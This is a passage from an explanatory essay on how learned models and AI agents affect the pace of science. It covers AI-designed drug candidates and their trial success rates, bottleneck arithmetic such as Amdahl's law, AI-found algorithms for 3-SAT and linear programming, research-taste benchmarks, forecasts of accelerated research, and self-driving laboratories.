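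Outsiders could not check the data, which supposedly came from inside one company. The AlphaFold studies rely mainly on public archives of structures, papers and patents, so other researchers can repeat the counts even if they dispute the comparisons.

### Drugs from learned models

A new drug has to pass three phases of trials before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November 2026, the FDA had not yet approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The tracker's most advanced candidates are these:

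| Drug | Disease | Stage in November 2026 | Role of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA review | Physics-based simulation and machine learning assessed over 13,000 compounds for a known target |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Phase 3, results expected in October 2029 | Generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Phase 3, results expected from late 2028 | AI improved an antibody's binding and how long it lasts in the body |

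The psoriasis drug zasocitinib works well, but it is doubtful evidence for learned models because much of the method used to find it was conventional simulation. The research president of Nimbus, the company that discovered it, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that it also beat an existing drug of the same type, with complete clearance in 35 percent of patients against 14 percent. The FDA should decide on approval by mid-March 2027.

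Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a clearer case. In a 12-week phase 2 trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

There is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug, so there is no agreed count. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials* (2024) was the first attempt to compare success rates. It found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1. According to IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, the study classed 67 of the 6,147 drugs in clinical development as AI-discovered and gave the historical phase 1 rate as 40 to 65 percent. IntuitionLabs also reports that about 40 percent of the AI-discovered drugs passed phase 2, which is normal.

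Newer data from IQVIA, a company that tracks clinical trials, fit the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed phase 1 over the latest three years, well above the rate at similar companies without AI. The two groups had similar success rates in phase 2, and too few drugs had finished phase 3 to compare. The sample is small, and success rates for the whole industry did not change.

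Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which depends on its chemistry. Phase 2 trials also test whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, and choosing the right target requires understanding the disease. Most programmes in Roland's sample used AI to design a molecule for a known target, so it makes sense that their advantage appears in phase 1 and not in phase 2.

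Most of the evidence on time saved before trials comes from the companies themselves. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing, a stage that usually takes four to six years. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that PsiThera moved a programme from its first hits to refining the best one in four months. These are probably some of the fastest cases, and companies have little reason to publicize slow ones. Roland reports that total development time across the industry grew in 2025, matching the longest of the past decade, because trials lasted longer, recruitment was slow and companies waited longer between trials.

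### Amdahl's law applied to a drug programme

Hill and Stein say a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Suppose a programme takes 12, with five years spent getting from a target to a candidate and seven on everything after that. Seven years is realistic because the FDA gives ranges of several months for phase 1, up to two years for phase 2 and up to four for phase 3, and these exclude animal tests, review and the gaps between trials.

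If one of the 12 years is spent waiting for calculations, making them instant speeds up the programme by a factor of only 12/11, or 1.09. If better predictions also cut laboratory work and shrink the first five years to Insilico's 18 months, the programme takes 8.5 years and runs 1.4 times as fast. Even if finding a candidate took no time, the speedup would be only 12/7, or 1.7.

Better predictions could help more by reducing failures. According to the FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI quotes, about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent pass phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent pass phase 3. Taking 27.5 percent for phase 3, the chance of passing all three is

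0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 0.064

so a company needs about 16 candidates in phase 1 for each one that passes phase 3. Amdahl's law covers only time, but a programme's output also depends on this ratio.

| Change | Years per programme | Candidates entering trials per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 |
| One year of calculation becomes instant | 11 | 16 |
| Finding a candidate takes 1.5 years instead of 5 | 8.5 | 16 |
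| Phase 1 success rises from 70% to 85% | 12 | 13 |
| Phase 2 success rises from 33% to 50% | 12 | 10 |
| Phase 2 rises to 50% and phase 3 to 41% | 12 | 7 |

Raising the success rates of both phase 2 and phase 3 by half would more than double the number of drugs that succeed from the same number of candidates. Faster calculation alone could produce as many extra drugs only if companies used the time saved to start many more programmes. They would then need many more trial patients, and slow recruitment is already one of the industry's problems.

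So far, learned models have improved only the phase 1 success rate, and the size of that gain depends on the baseline. A success rate of 75 percent sends 7 percent more drugs into phase 2 than the FDA's baseline of 70 percent, but 50 percent more than a baseline of 50 percent. Drugs then fail in the later phases at the usual rate.

### Demand for conventional simulation

Learned models don't seem to have made conventional simulation unnecessary. Research groups still request more time on the academic Anton 3 than is available, and molecular simulation still makes up a large share of the work on the biggest supercomputers. Demand for simulation might be even higher without learned models, but they also add to it, since training datasets such as OMol25 come from quantum calculations and ECMWF's learned forecasts start from data that its physical model helps produce.

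Chip design may limit simulation more than falling demand does. Many solvers calculate with 64-bit numbers so that rounding errors stay small over long runs, while neural networks work well with 16 bits or fewer. Chip makers that sell mainly to AI companies have good reason to devote more of each chip to low-precision arithmetic. Supercomputing centres buy from the same few vendors, so they may have to rewrite their solvers to use fewer bits or accept smaller gains from new machines. Some simulations can run at lower precision. Anton 3's pipelines already do, though its designers built them for one kind of simulation.

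### More time or a different bottleneck

Optimists can reasonably say that it is too early to expect new drugs from AlphaFold, because a programme that started from one of its structures in July 2021 would normally finish between 2031 and 2036. Basic research usually comes before drug testing, and Hill and Stein found that papers linking unsolved proteins to disease grew quickly from about 2023. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* reports that AlphaFold 2's reach, measured by citations, was still growing faster five years after its release, while the reach of other prominent advances in biology was levelling off.

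Evidence from structural biology suggests that the bottleneck is laboratory work rather than calculation. Sun and colleagues found that 20.5 percent of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold, and that adoption rose quickly and then levelled off. If most laboratories that want AlphaFold already have it, more time alone won't raise the number of structures they measure. The slow steps are growing crystals and purifying proteins, which AlphaFold does not do.

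The two explanations lead to different predictions for drugs. If the benefits are only delayed, tests of small molecules on newly predicted proteins should increase over the next few years, as biologists work out what those proteins do. Hill and Stein think this is possible, noting that approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of the estimated 4,500 human proteins that could be drug targets. If the bottleneck is knowing which targets matter in a disease, phase 2 success rates will stay the same however good the structures get. The phase 2 results so far fit the second explanation better, but most of those drugs were aimed at known targets, so the results are weak evidence of what AI could do by finding new ones.

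## AI agents, faster calculation and forecasts of research speed

If laboratory work now limits research more than calculation does, a faster solver or surrogate alone will do little to speed it up. General AI systems could help more because they also do some of the work around the calculation. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a long task on its own by writing programs, running them, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Agents can run simulations, train surrogates and rewrite the solvers that surrogates compete with.

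### Agents that run and rewrite scientific software

In September 2026, Anthropic described how its AI model Claude made more than 30 biomolecular models run about four times as fast. This gain is small compared with the speedup from replacing simulation with learned models, but the two multiply.

Faster software also speeds up an agent's work more than a person's. NVIDIA offers agents a set of tools that run on its graphics processors, and reports that one of them cuts the first analysis of 1.3 million cells from 52 minutes to 25 seconds. NVIDIA sells the processors and chose the baseline, so the factor of 125 may be too high. If it is right, a biologist who thinks for an hour between runs would complete each cycle of thinking and analysis only 1.9 times as fast, while an agent that thinks for one minute would complete it 37 times as fast.

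Agents also save researchers' time, which the break-even formula leaves out. Physicists thought the 20 percent saving in lattice QCD was too small to justify the human work involved, but it becomes worthwhile if an agent does that work.

The same agents can improve the conventional solver. Thümmler and Kuroda preferred improving the solver for their simulation of a collapsing star. If the solver becomes 100 times as fast, the computing time needed to train the surrogate equals that of 100 times as many solves, so the break-even count rises at least a hundredfold. By making programming easier, agents may therefore leave fewer problems for which a surrogate is worth training.

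### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

An agent can also save computing by running fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets them, while a fixed coding agent carries them out, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model writes code. Each run could use up to 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt at each problem as the baseline. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing has a multiplier of 2.

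Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average expert run. The uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there were only eight problems. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

That sudden acceleration disappears if the models are ranked by their final scores, which kept doubling every 14.6 months. Both trends can be real, because where extra computing raises a score only slowly, a small gain in score is equivalent to a large increase in computing. Forecasters who extrapolate the three-month doubling need a reason to prefer that measure.

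TasteVal also gives the model its problem, and models do worse when they have to judge which problems are worth working on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the estimated agreement among researchers is 77 percent. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

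*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The test is somewhat unfair because a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss.

### Exact algorithms found by AI

A new exact algorithm is a third way to speed up a calculation, besides faster chips and learned approximation. It gets the same answer as the old method in fewer operations, needs no training data, and has no error that builds up. If a computer has checked the proof that the algorithm is correct, nobody has to test it against a solver. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found several such algorithms for problems that people had been stuck on for decades.

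The most famous one concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether any choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of conditions with three variables each. Engineers turn tasks such as checking a chip design into questions of this kind. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Since 1999 many computer scientists had assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

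In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives its running time. Apart from a much smaller factor, the time is

2^(C·n·log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which the hypothesis ruled out. It shrinks extremely slowly, however. Even if C were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would still be 97 percent of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation, whose core a Claude model found on 16 October with no human input. Both groups had their proofs checked by the proof-checking program Lean.

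OpenAI's algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that the version with the running time above tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Computer scientists call such methods galactic algorithms, and Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, blames them on a habit of judging algorithms only by how they behave as problems grow without limit.

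Working 3-SAT programs use conflict-driven clause learning. The program guesses some values, follows the consequences until it reaches a contradiction, and adds a condition that stops it from repeating the mistake. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning. The new algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

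Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of linear limits, such as the cheapest mix of fuels that meets a specification. For earlier efficient algorithms, the guaranteed limit on arithmetic steps rose with the number of digits in the input. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) describes the algorithm that OpenAI released on 24 November, which has a reasonable limit that doesn't depend on the digits. Nobody seems to have published timings that show it is faster than existing programs. A large gain would be surprising, because those programs already work with numbers of a fixed length, usually 64 bits.

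On the same day, OpenAI disproved a conjecture about the simplex method, the classic way of solving linear programs by moving from corner to corner of a many-sided shape. The disproof shows that some shapes have no short route between some of their corners. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, thinks this matters little in practice. Real simplex programs shift the limits slightly before they start, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts is efficient.

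*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists two other results that bear more directly on simulation. The first is a faster exact Fourier transform, the operation that molecular dynamics programs use to handle distant charges on a grid. The second is a way to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, where the schoolbook method takes n³. Matrix work is a main reason that the computation needed for density functional theory (DFT) grows as the cube of the number of electrons. At an exponent of 2.25, ten times as many electrons would take about 180 times as much computation instead of 1,000 times.

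That saving is hypothetical, because matrix methods with record exponents have so far been faster only for matrices larger than anyone uses, and there is no sign yet that this one is different. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI has since proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent.

AI-written algorithms are already useful where a proof isn't required. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave models a single prompt about managing stock, directing queues or choosing which products to offer. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol matched or beat the best existing method on almost every test case, even when it had to write the algorithm before seeing the cases. Such an algorithm could still fail on an unusual case, but a company can test it on a simulated warehouse before using it.

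### What the forecasts assume

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The forecast depends on AI doing a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out, rather than on faster simulation. Amodei accepted that cells and patients take time to respond and that some data don't exist yet, but expected AI to work around these limits over time, for instance with better instruments and with drugs that work so clearly that trials can be short.

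King wrote in August 2026 that machines can already automate the individual components of science and that the remaining problem is joining them. King also thinks the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for AI that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, is ahead of schedule.

Sceptics think experiments and institutions determine how fast research moves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that a technology spreads only as fast as organisations can adapt to it. Economists have a related argument that an essential task that is hard to improve ends up limiting growth, however good everything else becomes. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this bottleneck argument to AI in 2017. The 2026 paper on the novelty bottleneck, described in the first section, applies it to human judgement.

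A standard formula from economics shows where the two sides differ. Suppose calculation accounts for a share f of research and becomes s times as productive, while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor

[f·s^ρ + (1 − f)]^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how easily calculation can replace the other inputs. At ρ = −1 the formula is exactly Amdahl's law. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes s^f, and at ρ = 1 calculation can replace everything else completely. Take f = 0.2 and s = 1,000. Research output rises 1.25-fold at ρ = −1, 4-fold at ρ = 0 and 200-fold at ρ = 1.

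The dispute is therefore largely about ρ, which nobody has measured well for science as a whole. Laboratories kept measuring protein structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold's release, so predicted structures evidently did not replace measured ones for most purposes. This suggests that ρ is low in structural biology. Agents could raise it, because they can do more kinds of work than a structure predictor.

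Drug development shows what a tenfold speedup would require. In the 12-year programme described earlier, seven years come after the choice of a candidate. Even a drug chosen on the first day of a five-year window would not finish trials in time, so at today's trial lengths no patient results could guide a second round of drugs. Output could still rise tenfold without shorter trials if far fewer drugs failed. About 6 percent of the drugs that enter trials now pass all three phases. Raising that tenfold would require a success rate of about 86 percent in each phase, compared with 33 percent in phase 2 today. Amodei's forecast requires some mixture of fewer failures, shorter trials and many more programmes in parallel.

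### Three conditions in five fields

Learned models have done best where researchers had a large body of trustworthy data, answers were easy to check, and calculation was the slow step. Five fields meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Field | Large body of trustworthy data? | Cheap checks? | Is calculation the slow step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, and each checked proof adds to it | Yes, by proof checker | Mostly |
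| AI research | Yes, experiments produce it | Yes for benchmark scores, no for safety | Often |
| Protein design | Yes for structures, less for binding | Moderately, in a laboratory | No longer |
| Materials | Yes for DFT, little from experiments | By DFT yes, by making the material no | Only in the search |
| Clinical medicine | Little on which targets help patients | No, trials take years | No |

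Mathematics best meets all three conditions. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in and checking the details of a human proof. Less than five years later, AI systems were finding proofs themselves. This is strong evidence that research can speed up greatly once checking is automatic, but weak evidence about fields where results must be tested on patients or in a furnace.

AI research comes next, because its experiments are themselves calculations. Better software can also speed up the research that produces it. Some forecasters model this as

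dS/dt = R·S^(1−β)

where S is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, and β (beta) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Research effort here is the number of experiments times the skill in choosing them, which is the skill TasteVal tries to measure. If research effort rises in proportion to S, growth speeds up when β is below 1 and slows down when it is above 1. The number of experiments also depends on chips, which don't multiply as easily as software.

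In protein design, models have made calculation so fast that laboratory work now limits the speed of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a test in which Claude designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded for 14. Two outside laboratories did the measurements, so this is better evidence than a benchmark score. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* adds that in four of the six design contests used for comparison, Claude could see the human entries, though Anthropic had told it not to start from existing binders. Anthropic calls designing a binder "just the first step", and finding out whether one helps patients as a drug takes the same trials as for any other molecule.

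For materials, the speedup depends on the question. There is plenty of data on whether crystals are stable according to DFT, and a new prediction is easy to check. There is much less data on whether anyone can make a crystal or whether it would survive ten years in a battery, and those predictions are hard to check. The dispute over GNoME's 381,000 crystals was essentially about this difference.

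Clinical medicine, where people hope for the most from faster research, meets none of the three conditions. Faster calculation helps there mainly by improving what enters trials.

### Making the missing data

Governments and companies can change the first condition by producing data specifically to train models. OMol25 and the British OpenBind project, both described earlier, are examples. The Protein Data Bank took about fifty years to accumulate, and researchers in other fields want training data sooner than that.

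The largest public effort is the Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy announced in the autumn of 2025. AZoM's *SLAC'S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a plan to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, datasets and AI tools across the country in one platform, with the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That is about 7 percent growth a year, far below Amodei's forecast. The goal is still ambitious, because speeding up a single step can double the pace of research only if that step takes at least half the time.

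SLAC, a national laboratory in California, is an example of what the mission can draw on. Its X-ray laser will fire up to a million pulses a second and could produce up to 40 terabytes of data a second, or more than a billion terabytes in a year of continuous running. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, whose data SLAC also handles, will send out about 7 million alerts a night about changes in the sky. Nobody can look through that much data by hand, so calculation is a slow step here, and learned models that sort the data as it arrives should help.

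More data will not by itself fill the gaps that limited earlier models, such as the shortage of RNA structures. Data from a telescope or an X-ray laser will help only if someone chooses experiments that target those gaps.

Automated laboratories are better suited to filling them, because software chooses each experiment based on the last result. King traces the idea to two robots, Adam and Eve. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments that would best distinguish between them, and updated the hypotheses based on the results. Eve searched for drug compounds, using each round of results to choose the next tests. Chemists and materials scientists now call a laboratory that works like Eve a self-driving laboratory. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests designed proteins, including some designed by Claude, expects a general model to plan the work, specialist models to predict structures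 and propose designs, and an automated laboratory to make the measurements.

This provides both checks and data, since each measurement tests a prediction and then becomes a training example. Failed experiments also stay in the record, whereas journals mostly leave them out. But a self-driving laboratory can only do the kind of experiment its builders set up, and some steps take as long as before. For example, a robot can run more yeast cultures at once and work through the night, but each culture still needs the same time to grow.
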